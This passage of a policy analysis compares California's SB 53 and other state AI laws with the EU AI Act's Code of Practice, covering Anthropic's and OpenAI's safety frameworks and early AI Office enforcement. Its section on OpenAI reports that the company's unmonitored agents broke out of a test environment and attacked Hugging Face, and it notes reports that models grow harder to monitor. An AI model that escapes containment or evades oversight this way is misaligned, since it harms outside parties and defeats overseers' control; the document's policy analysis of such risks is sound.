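
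In the EU, the AI Office can challenge a company's safety framework if it is not state of the art. The Commission's role as supervisor comes from the DSA, but the state-of-the-art standard does not, because the DSA has no document equivalent to a safety framework.

#### What the regulator and the public see

Wiener's office pointed out that companies give their EU disclosures privately to an agency, while their disclosures in California are less detailed but public. California's officials receive little non-public information beyond incident reports and the summaries about internal use.

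California's law gives the public more information than the EU rules do. A large developer must publish its whole framework, apart from redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU rules would have been more open if the AI Act's negotiators had kept the DSA's requirement to publish risk reports. California probably took the idea of publication from the companies, which were already publishing their frameworks and system cards.

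#### Release

SB 53 does not require a company to hold back a dangerous model. It only makes the company's own promises enforceable.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that can give expert-level help with biological weapons unless a filter blocks such requests. If it releases the model without the filter, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If it first removes the promise and then publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, it seems to have broken no rule. A company that had signed the Code would still have to show the AI Office that the risk was acceptable.

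The DSA cannot explain this difference, because it doesn't require a platform to stay closed until its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's ban comes from the company policies, and California's lawmakers chose not to make such a ban compulsory.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and does not require independent audits. As amended, it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.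 They must also register with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of its costs.

Illinois's requirement of an annual audit at the company's expense, with a published report, is very similar to what the DSA requires of large platforms, which also pay the Commission a supervisory fee. Yet Illinois seems to have taken nothing from the DSA. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects for the framework that repeat California's almost word for word, and California's lawmakers had already considered audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the Californian and New York laws because they rely on what companies report about themselves. This understates the AI Office's powers and the Code's rules on outside evaluators, but it is correct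 that only Illinois requires an annual audit.

The Illinois auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks. That section does not set a minimum level of safety, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would let a developer comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. It is not the bill that Pritzker signed.

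### Other reasons for the differences

SB 53's history shows how much politics shaped the law. The September analysis lists changes that lawmakers made to address opposition, including dropping the audits and cutting the maximum penalty. They also made companies' assessments of internal use confidential, although the July version would have required companies to publish them. The final law also doesn't require companies to publish their reasons for releasing a model despite a catastrophic risk. The July version would have required this, much as companies have to justify their decision to the AI Office in a Model Report.

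| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | SB 53 as passed | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New board to oversee developers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

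California's legislature had no equivalent of the DSA to draw on, but it still passed SB 1047, which included a specialist regulator, outside audits and a ban on dangerous releases. If Newsom had signed the bill, Californian law would have looked much more like the EU rules, and in some respects would have been stricter. SB 53 therefore lacks these features more because of the veto and the opposition than because California had no platform law.

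Legal tradition matters too. The Commission can investigate and fine a company directly, as it has long done in competition cases, while California's attorney general has to go to court. The EU was also writing the main law for its whole market, whereas a state law has to give way to federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

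Another difference is that SB 53 is a statute, whereas many of the EU rules in this comparison come from the Code. But the AI Act itself requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe their approach to doing so and then follow it.

The DSA explains the range of harms covered by the EU rules better than any of these other explanations. SB 1047, both versions of SB 53 and the Illinois law differ in strictness, but all concentrate on catastrophes. Only the EU rules also require developers to look for risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

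## What companies and the AI Office have done since August 2025

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a voluntary safety policy and a newer document for complying with the law. The legal documents cover risks that the voluntary policies leave out, and the companies can revise the voluntary policies separately. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge in its voluntary policy to pause development if its safeguards fell short, although it had signed the Code, which contains a similar rule.

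### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, and presented it as its framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements". When Anthropic later explained the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it listed the EU's Code among the requirements that the compliance framework helps the company meet.

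Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophes it prioritises most, and will use separate documents where the law requires more or something different. California's law requires Anthropic to follow its separate compliance framework, so the company can presumably change the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking that law.

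OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Its new *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its EU Framework. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach and said that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The older policy tracks three kinds of ability: chemical and biological, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

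| Document | Date | Relation to the Code | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Voluntary; leaves further legal duties to other documents | Chemical and biological | No threshold | Misaligned AI and automated research | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | For California's law and other legal requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by July 2026 |
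| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | Voluntary; predates the final Code | Chemical and biological | Yes | Self-improvement | Not tracked |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Public summary of the EU Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, though most tiers are exploratory | Yes, but without tiers |

Google DeepMind and xAI issued new versions of their safety policies within three months of the Code's publication. The Future of Life Institute dates xAI's Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to 22 September. In that version, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. The Code required signatories to cover this risk, but the company may have had its own reasons for adding it.

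Microsoft and Mistral AI have also signed the Code. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework only where necessary, so the public may never see how some of them have responded to its requirements.

### What the new documents took from the Code

Both companies have claimed that the law followed their own safety practices. OpenAI wrote that signing the Code reinforced safety measures it had pioneered, and Anthropic said that voluntary policies like its own had helped to inform the laws in California, New York and the EU. Their new documents show that the law has also influenced the companies.

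For example, OpenAI stopped treating harmful manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported, but included it in its document for regulators thirteen months later. Anthropic did not list manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but by July 2026 it listed manipulation among the risks the framework covers. California's law does not cover manipulation as a separate risk, so the Code is the more likely reason for these additions.

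Anthropic also left manipulation out of the law on catastrophic risks it proposed in June 2026, when it could choose the risks itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four categories as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control and automated AI research.

So far, the Code has changed which risks OpenAI lists more than which ones it measures. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still developing a method for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. This is plausible, because their effect depends partly on how many people they reach. But the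 Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. METR had the same difficulty with its template for developers.

The rest of OpenAI's document combines several sources:

- The main headings follow the Code's sequence, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. OpenAI also promises to record the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", a requirement it shares with the Code's Model Report.
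- California's law supplied the figures for deaths and property damage in OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, and part of its definition of loss of control.
- The top tier for cyberattacks is close to the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's 2023 policy.
- OpenAI says that its approach draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. It also mentions ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework.

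OpenAI thus took much of the document's structure from the law and its thresholds largely from its own policy.

The DSA's influence is much harder to find. It should be clearest in the search for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, but OpenAI's public list and Anthropic's summary of its framework include only those four. The closest match to the DSA is OpenAI's description of manipulation, which mentions election interference and harm to democratic processes. The companies may have looked for other risks and found none that qualified, but they have not visibly added any to the risks they manage.

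### What only the AI Office can see

OpenAI gives the AI Office its full EU Framework and the public a summary. OpenAI describes its tiers in words, and outsiders can't tell whether the full version uses test scores to mark where each tier begins, whether it has tiers for manipulation, or how large its safety margins are. As one example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

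Companies also don't have to publish their full Model Reports or the record of times they broke their own rules. Readers of a public summary can therefore tell whether a company has adopted the Code's categories, but not whether it complies with the Code. Only the AI Office can compare a company's promises with its full reports, and the Office still depends heavily on what the company provides.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

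Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of other companies from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the more ambitious ones if other companies do not.

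Anthropic said that the original policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to develop better filters against dangerous requests about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models came close to thresholds and Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had crossed them.

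Biology was the main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time a study like this is finished, more powerful models are available. Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

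Anthropic also expected that a single company could not achieve some later safeguards alone. RAND had concluded that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Governments had acted slowly on safety and had prioritized competitiveness and economic growth over it. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

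In the policy itself, Anthropic emphasizes competition most. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

#### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones. In the report, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models, its board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve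 the report.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also promises to do so if it has not yet matched its leading competitors' safeguards and has strong evidence that all of them can contain the risk of catastrophe. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

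That definition excludes a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon but can't automate AI research. For such a model, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the two promises don't cover.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. The revisions gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. They also reduced the minimum audience for a fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees.

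#### Objections to the change

Anthropic's new policy allows a version of the argument about competitors' models that its first policy ruled out. A pledge to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before keeping it became hard. Under the two remaining promises, Anthropic itself decides whether it is in the lead and whether its rivals' safeguards are strong enough.

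In December 2025, Anthropic praised California's law because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", for instance as competition intensifies. Two months later, Anthropic abandoned one of its own commitments, although it did so openly and explained its reasons at length.

It counts in Anthropic's favour that a company that expects to break a promise should say so in advance, and METR's 2023 proposal had allowed for this. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total danger. This gives the public more information than before, but leaves it to others to stop the company if the risk is too high.

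### What the Code still requires of Anthropic

The Code's rule on when to proceed makes no exception for competition. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model poses an unacceptable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. Under its own policy, Anthropic could argue in a Risk Report that its model would add little to the danger, obtain the two approvals and go ahead. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, it would have to keep the model off the market until it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It could try to build the competition argument into its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to defend that definition to the AI Office.

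Anthropic had relaxed other parts of its policy before it relaxed the pledge. The policy's changelog lists earlier changes, several of which concern features that the Code kept in some form.

| What Anthropic relaxed | When | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sixfold buffer between its tests and the danger level | October 2024 | An "appropriate" safety margin |
| A promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | March 2025 | At least one tier above the level the model has reached |
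| Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders, at its ASL-3 level | May 2025 | A Security Goal that covers insiders |
| The pledge to pause if safeguards fall short | February 2026 | No proceeding while the risk is unacceptable |

Anthropic, which had pioneered the 2023 approach, made the first three changes before the Commission published the final Code. It was therefore loosening its own version while the drafters were turning parts of the approach into EU rules. Like Anthropic's 2024 version, the Code does not set a size for the safety margin, and in that respect it is looser than the 2023 policy. Anthropic dropped its fixed margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to justify a precise figure.

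Anthropic's doubts about thresholds also apply to the Code, which requires measurable tiers. The company writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The safety margin partly solves this, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they err on the side of caution in practice. But if a model stays in the ambiguous range for years, the margin will decide the outcome more often than the test does.

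Anthropic is still bound by a commitment it made to the EU, which is much like the one it withdrew. The Commission had no power to enforce that EU commitment from February until August 2026.

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber abilities.

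OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the work on Astra and on cybersecurity research would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard. OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly and tightened their network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

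OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. During training runs for its most capable models, it now requires monitoring of every token (a small piece of text) that the model produces. This takes about 20% more computing, according to The Next Web. That is a considerable expense, and a company would bear it more easily if its competitors had to do the same.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI paused this work because of the attack and its own threshold, without an order from a regulator. Its EU Framework, the document it wrote for regulators, is less suited to the problem. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. The Code also covers development and internal use. An attack by the company's own agents would seem to call for a review of the framework. The AI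 Office would receive the revised version, but the public might not.

OpenAI may have reorganised too. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and divided the work among other groups, but the summary is weak evidence. If it is correct, OpenAI would have to ensure that someone still held each responsibility required by Commitment 8, and describe the new arrangement in its EU Framework.

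### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The new requests were titled "Simple request for information", but under Article 91 a company can be fined if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

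According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some news reports combine the two. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), for example, described the Commission in October as reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. It added that a request does not establish a breach.

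The safety questions covered independent outside evaluations, monitoring after release, and protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. Outside evaluators and threats from AI models inside a company both appear in the Code but not in Article 55. The AI Office therefore seems to have used the Code to decide what to ask, which gives the choices of the Code's drafters an effect beyond the wording of the Act.

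In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise, the Commission was also building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The environments could make the AI Office less dependent on companies' own test results.

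In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, suggested that warnings from within the industry that AI might one day wipe out humanity could be marketing. But she added that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her view is close to the Code's rule and leaves little room for Anthropic's argument about competitors.

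The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from 28 October, explains how to carry out Commitment 8 and includes a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility within a company. It interprets the text using ordinary methods of EU law and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. The comparison is fitting because the commitment has its origins in general risk management.

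In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises from a report by Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem the Code's rules on Model Reports already covered.

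In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called for the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without an annual audit like the DSA's, most of this checking falls to the AI Office.

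## Where the two sources conflict

A company safety framework is based on what one developer is willing to promise, while the DSA is based on public interests that companies must protect. The EU rules combine the two, which conflict on four questions: who decides how much risk is acceptable, how good a company's safety measures have to be, which harms count, and whether the rules cover a model the company never releases.

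### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, each company defines the risk tiers it will use to judge its own models. It has to justify them to the AI Office, but the Code does not set a level of acceptable risk. This was natural in a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's in 2023, when the company could set its own tiers because nobody had required it to set any. Under the AI Act, tiers of the same kind determine whether a company has done enough to protect public health, public security and "society as a whole".

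In *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, Palumbo (2025) argues that EU constitutional law may not allow this. He describes the companies and the Commission together as "systemic risk managers", and his later article calls the companies' power "quasi-regulatory". The risk managers have to interpret values that lawmakers left undefined. For instance, the DSA requires platforms to protect "civic discourse", but no EU law defines the term. The risk managers may then have to weigh those values against fundamental rights, which he considers a political choice.

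Palumbo draws his test for political choices from EU court rulings, some in the *Meroni* line of cases and others on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which limits what the Commission may add to a law. He reads them to mean that only the legislature may balance competing interests on a controversial question, give concrete form to key treaty objectives, or lay the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. For example, the legislature must decide when coastguards may restrict the liberty of people they intercept at sea. Palumbo thinks managing systemic risk consists almost entirely of choices like these, but he claims only that the two laws risk breaching constitutional principles.

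The AI Office can reject a company's justification, and the courts can overrule the Office. The Office sees the unredacted framework, and because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, a company can't defend a lax risk tier by showing that it followed the right steps.

Moving the decision from a company to the AI Office would address only half of Palumbo's complaint, the half about private power. He also counts the Commission, which the AI Office is part of, among the risk managers, and he worries that it will make political choices that belong to the legislature.

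The AI Office would also need a basis for rejecting a company's risk limit. Suppose one company accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and another accepts 1 in 10,000 (both figures are invented). The AI Office can object if the second company's reasoning is poor or its tests are weak. But if both companies argue their case well, Article 55 and the Code provide no basis for deciding which figure is right, so the AI Office would in effect set the limit itself if it rejected the second.

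Palumbo's argument applies less to AI models than to platforms. Platforms often reduce risk by removing or demoting lawful posts, which directly restricts what their users can say. A developer that filters out questions about nerve agents restricts users much less, and hardly anyone disputes that such weapons are bad. People do disagree about how much risk is tolerable, but that disagreement is partly technical, and medical-device makers already make similar judgements under EU product law.

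Harmful manipulation is harder to defend in this way. The Code describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or important decision-makers. If a political party uses a model to write a different message for each voter, some people will call it distortion and others good campaigning. Deciding between these views is the kind of choice Palumbo has in mind.

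The Code gives companies even more freedom over any other risks they identify, including the most political ones, such as risks to democratic processes. If capability tiers don't suit such a risk, Measure 4.1 lets companies use "other appropriate" criteria, which don't have to be measurable.

### How good a company's measures have to be

The Code seldom says exactly how much testing or protection is enough. It relies on general terms, which the drafters defined in a glossary:

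- "Best practice" means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves as the ones that best assess and mitigate the risks "at any given point in time".
- "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

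The first definition suits company safety frameworks, since METR hoped that developers would compare their policies and improve them. It is odd in a law, because under the Code it makes the companies' shared opinion part of the standard they have to meet. The DSA requires a platform's measures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and that test does not include what other platforms think.

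#### If every company weakened its policy at once

Suppose five companies make all the systemic-risk models. Each has experts spend 200 hours trying to get dangerous biological knowledge out of a new model, and each promises to halt development if its security isn't ready. Then, within a month, all five cut the testing to 40 hours and drop the promise.

Best practice could fall immediately, because the words "at any given point in time" make it hard to hold the companies to what they accepted last year. But the definition depends on what companies accept as best, which can differ from what they do. If they cut the testing to save money but admit that longer tests find more, 200 hours is arguably still best practice. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause but kept recommending the stricter safeguards to the whole industry, presumably because it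 still thought they were better.

The state of the art should hold up fairly well for testing, because outside researchers would continue their work. If a university team showed that 300 hours of testing reveals abilities that 40 hours does not, the five companies would be well behind the latest research.

The promise to halt is more vulnerable. A university can propose a rule about when to halt development, but it has no frontier model to apply the rule to. Once all five companies have given up the promise, it is unclear from the glossary whether the forefront of "governance" would be a published proposal that nobody follows or the least weak of the five policies.

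Some requirements would not change. Measure 4.2 forbids a signatory to proceed while a risk is unacceptable, regardless of its current voluntary policy. The four compulsory risks would stay, as would the need for a tier above the level the model has reached. The companies could loosen only the details the Code leaves to them, such as where a tier begins, how large the safety margin is and how long the tests last, but these details largely determine how strict the rules are in practice.

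#### Whether the companies' agreement would protect them

The five companies could not rely on their agreement alone. The definition of "appropriate" refers to a measure's purpose, and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves risk assessment and mitigation. According to the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. The AI Office could therefore tell all five that 40 hours is too short.

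Courts have taken a similar view of other industries. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm. Its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, and the court rejected the defence that radios were not yet standard equipment.

The companies might describe the cut as progress, since under another recital a more efficient method counts as an advance in the state of the art if a company can demonstrate that it is equally safe. They would have to show that 40 hours of testing finds what 200 hours found. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep a justification for relying on a particular practice and give it to the AI Office on request.

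This depends on someone outside the companies knowing enough to contradict them. Five policies could weaken together without a conspiracy, since each company has a reason to relax its policy once a competitor has done so. The AI Office would then need independent evaluators, academic research or its own tests to show that the old standard was better.

### Which harms count

The Code has two lists of harms. Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, harm to animals, concentration of power, and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Appendix 1.4 lists only the four compulsory risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The broad list resembles the DSA's, while the short one, apart from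 manipulation, resembles a company safety framework.

A company has to treat the four risks as systemic for every model. A harm on the broad list counts as systemic only if the company examines it and concludes that it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

That definition favours the short list, because it requires a risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Many harms on the broad list don't require an advanced model. For example, image generators well behind the frontier can already make fake nude pictures of real people.

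#### What "specific" might mean

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe three ways to read the requirement.

On the first reading, a risk qualifies only if its whole category is new with the most advanced models. This would exclude far too much, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. Even some of the four compulsory risks might not qualify.

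On the second reading, a systemic risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in older ones. Even if older models give a little help with a biological weapon, the risk is systemic if the newest ones give much more.

The third only requires the risk to come from something the most advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too. Writing text would count as such a capability, so discrimination and false information would easily qualify.

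Hacker and his co-authors would prefer a broad reading, but they conclude that the narrower one is correct as the law stands. It fits the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines probability and severity, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. In its guidelines, the Commission also treats high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

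The second reading can have strange results. In this invented example, each figure is a harm's probability multiplied by its severity:

| Harm | Older models | Most advanced models | Systemic on the second reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | 1 | 20 | Yes |
| Discrimination in hiring | 100 | 105 | Probably not |
| False medical advice | 100 | 70 | Probably not |

The weapons risk is the smallest of the three, even with the most advanced models, but it is the only one that rises sharply as models advance. The other two cause more harm but could still fall outside the definition.

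#### The case for the DSA's approach

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because the DSA explicitly names non-discrimination. A platform also keeps its duties under the DSA for as long as it has enough users, however advanced its technology is. But an AI model may cease to be among the most advanced when a competitor releases a better one, and its risks would then no longer count as systemic, even if people used it exactly as before.

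They also object to the AI Act's requirement that a risk affect the EU market, because discrimination violates people's dignity even if its economic effects are small or hard to trace. They would read "market" broadly for now, to include the rights that EU law protects within it, and would eventually remove the requirement. The DSA has no such requirement, although both laws rest on the same treaty article about the internal market.

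One proposed test of systemic risk has four criteria: the scale of the damage, whether there is collective harm beyond the harm to individuals, whether the damage can be reversed, and whether failures can spread unpredictably. The test does not depend on how advanced the model is. For example, if hundreds of employers screen applicants with the same biased model, it may reject the same people everywhere, and no single employer would see the whole problem.

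When the authors apply the AI Act to three examples, the gap is smaller than their criticism suggests. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk. The evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed, but some studies find that implicit bias increases with size, and people use the most advanced models more widely. They also count environmental damage as one, because the largest models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water.

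Hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, are the difficult case. The authors cite Chelli and colleagues, who in 2024 measured a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the lower rate for GPT-4 matters because a risk that shrinks as models improve is hard to call specific to the best ones. The authors see only a "narrow road" to including hallucinations, because advanced models make their mistakes more convincingly.

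On this analysis, the AI Act can already cover two of the three harms. The Code has the bigger gap, because its short list includes none of them.

#### The case for the short list

Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to limit the duties to certain models, such as sparing smaller companies, giving everyone a clear rule and letting the regulator concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. They want the AI Act to state such limits openly, in a separate test of which companies have duties, without implying that other models pose no systemic risk.

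A short list of harms also has advantages. Before anyone uses a model, its developer can test whether it can explain how to make a pathogen. Whether a model discriminates in hiring depends much more on how an employer uses it, so it makes sense to regulate the hiring system, as the AI Act's high-risk rules do. Discrimination and privacy law also apply. But few other EU rules would make a developer check whether its model can evade human control. A company that had to give twenty harms equal attention might also do a poor job on the worst of them.

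This defence is incomplete because, as Hacker and colleagues note, many ordinary chatbots don't fall under the high-risk rules. A false statement in an ordinary conversation may therefore fall outside both sets of duties.

A company can't ignore the broad list without telling the AI Office, because it has to describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks of all five types. The Code's recitals also invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are poor, and call on companies to consider how quickly people are adopting their models. The European Commission mentions fundamental rights first among its examples of systemic risks. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject a one-line dismissal of the broad list. So far, though, the public documents from OpenAI and Anthropic name only the four compulsory risks.

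### Models that never leave the company

The original company policies covered models that only staff could use. A thief can steal such a model, an employee can misuse it, and it can do damage by itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Internal models also tend to be the most capable. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites METR's finding that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

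The AI Act, however, depends heavily on when a company places a model on the market. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore conclude that Chapter V does not cover a model outsiders cannot use.

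#### What recital 97 and the guidelines add

That conclusion is too simple. Pistillo traces a route from internal use to the duties in Chapter V:

1. A company builds its own model into an AI system, such as a coding assistant with access to the company's files.
2. It makes the assistant available to its staff in the EU, and so puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.

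Most internal use would follow this route, because a model is not much use to staff without software around it. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal processes, but the exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so the company could not rely on it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count some internal use as placing a model on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reproduces the Guidelines' examples. Most are familiar, such as offering the model for download or through an app. The last is internal use that is essential to serving the company's customers or that affects people's rights in the EU. The claim that internal use falls outside the Act is therefore wrong as a general statement of the Commission's view.

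A company could still contest that view by arguing that lawmakers deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule on models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A recital can help judges interpret an article but can't override it.

Pistillo replies that this would be perverse, because the Act would then cover an internal system built on a small, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model. The argument is persuasive, although laws sometimes have odd gaps.

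#### The research exceptions

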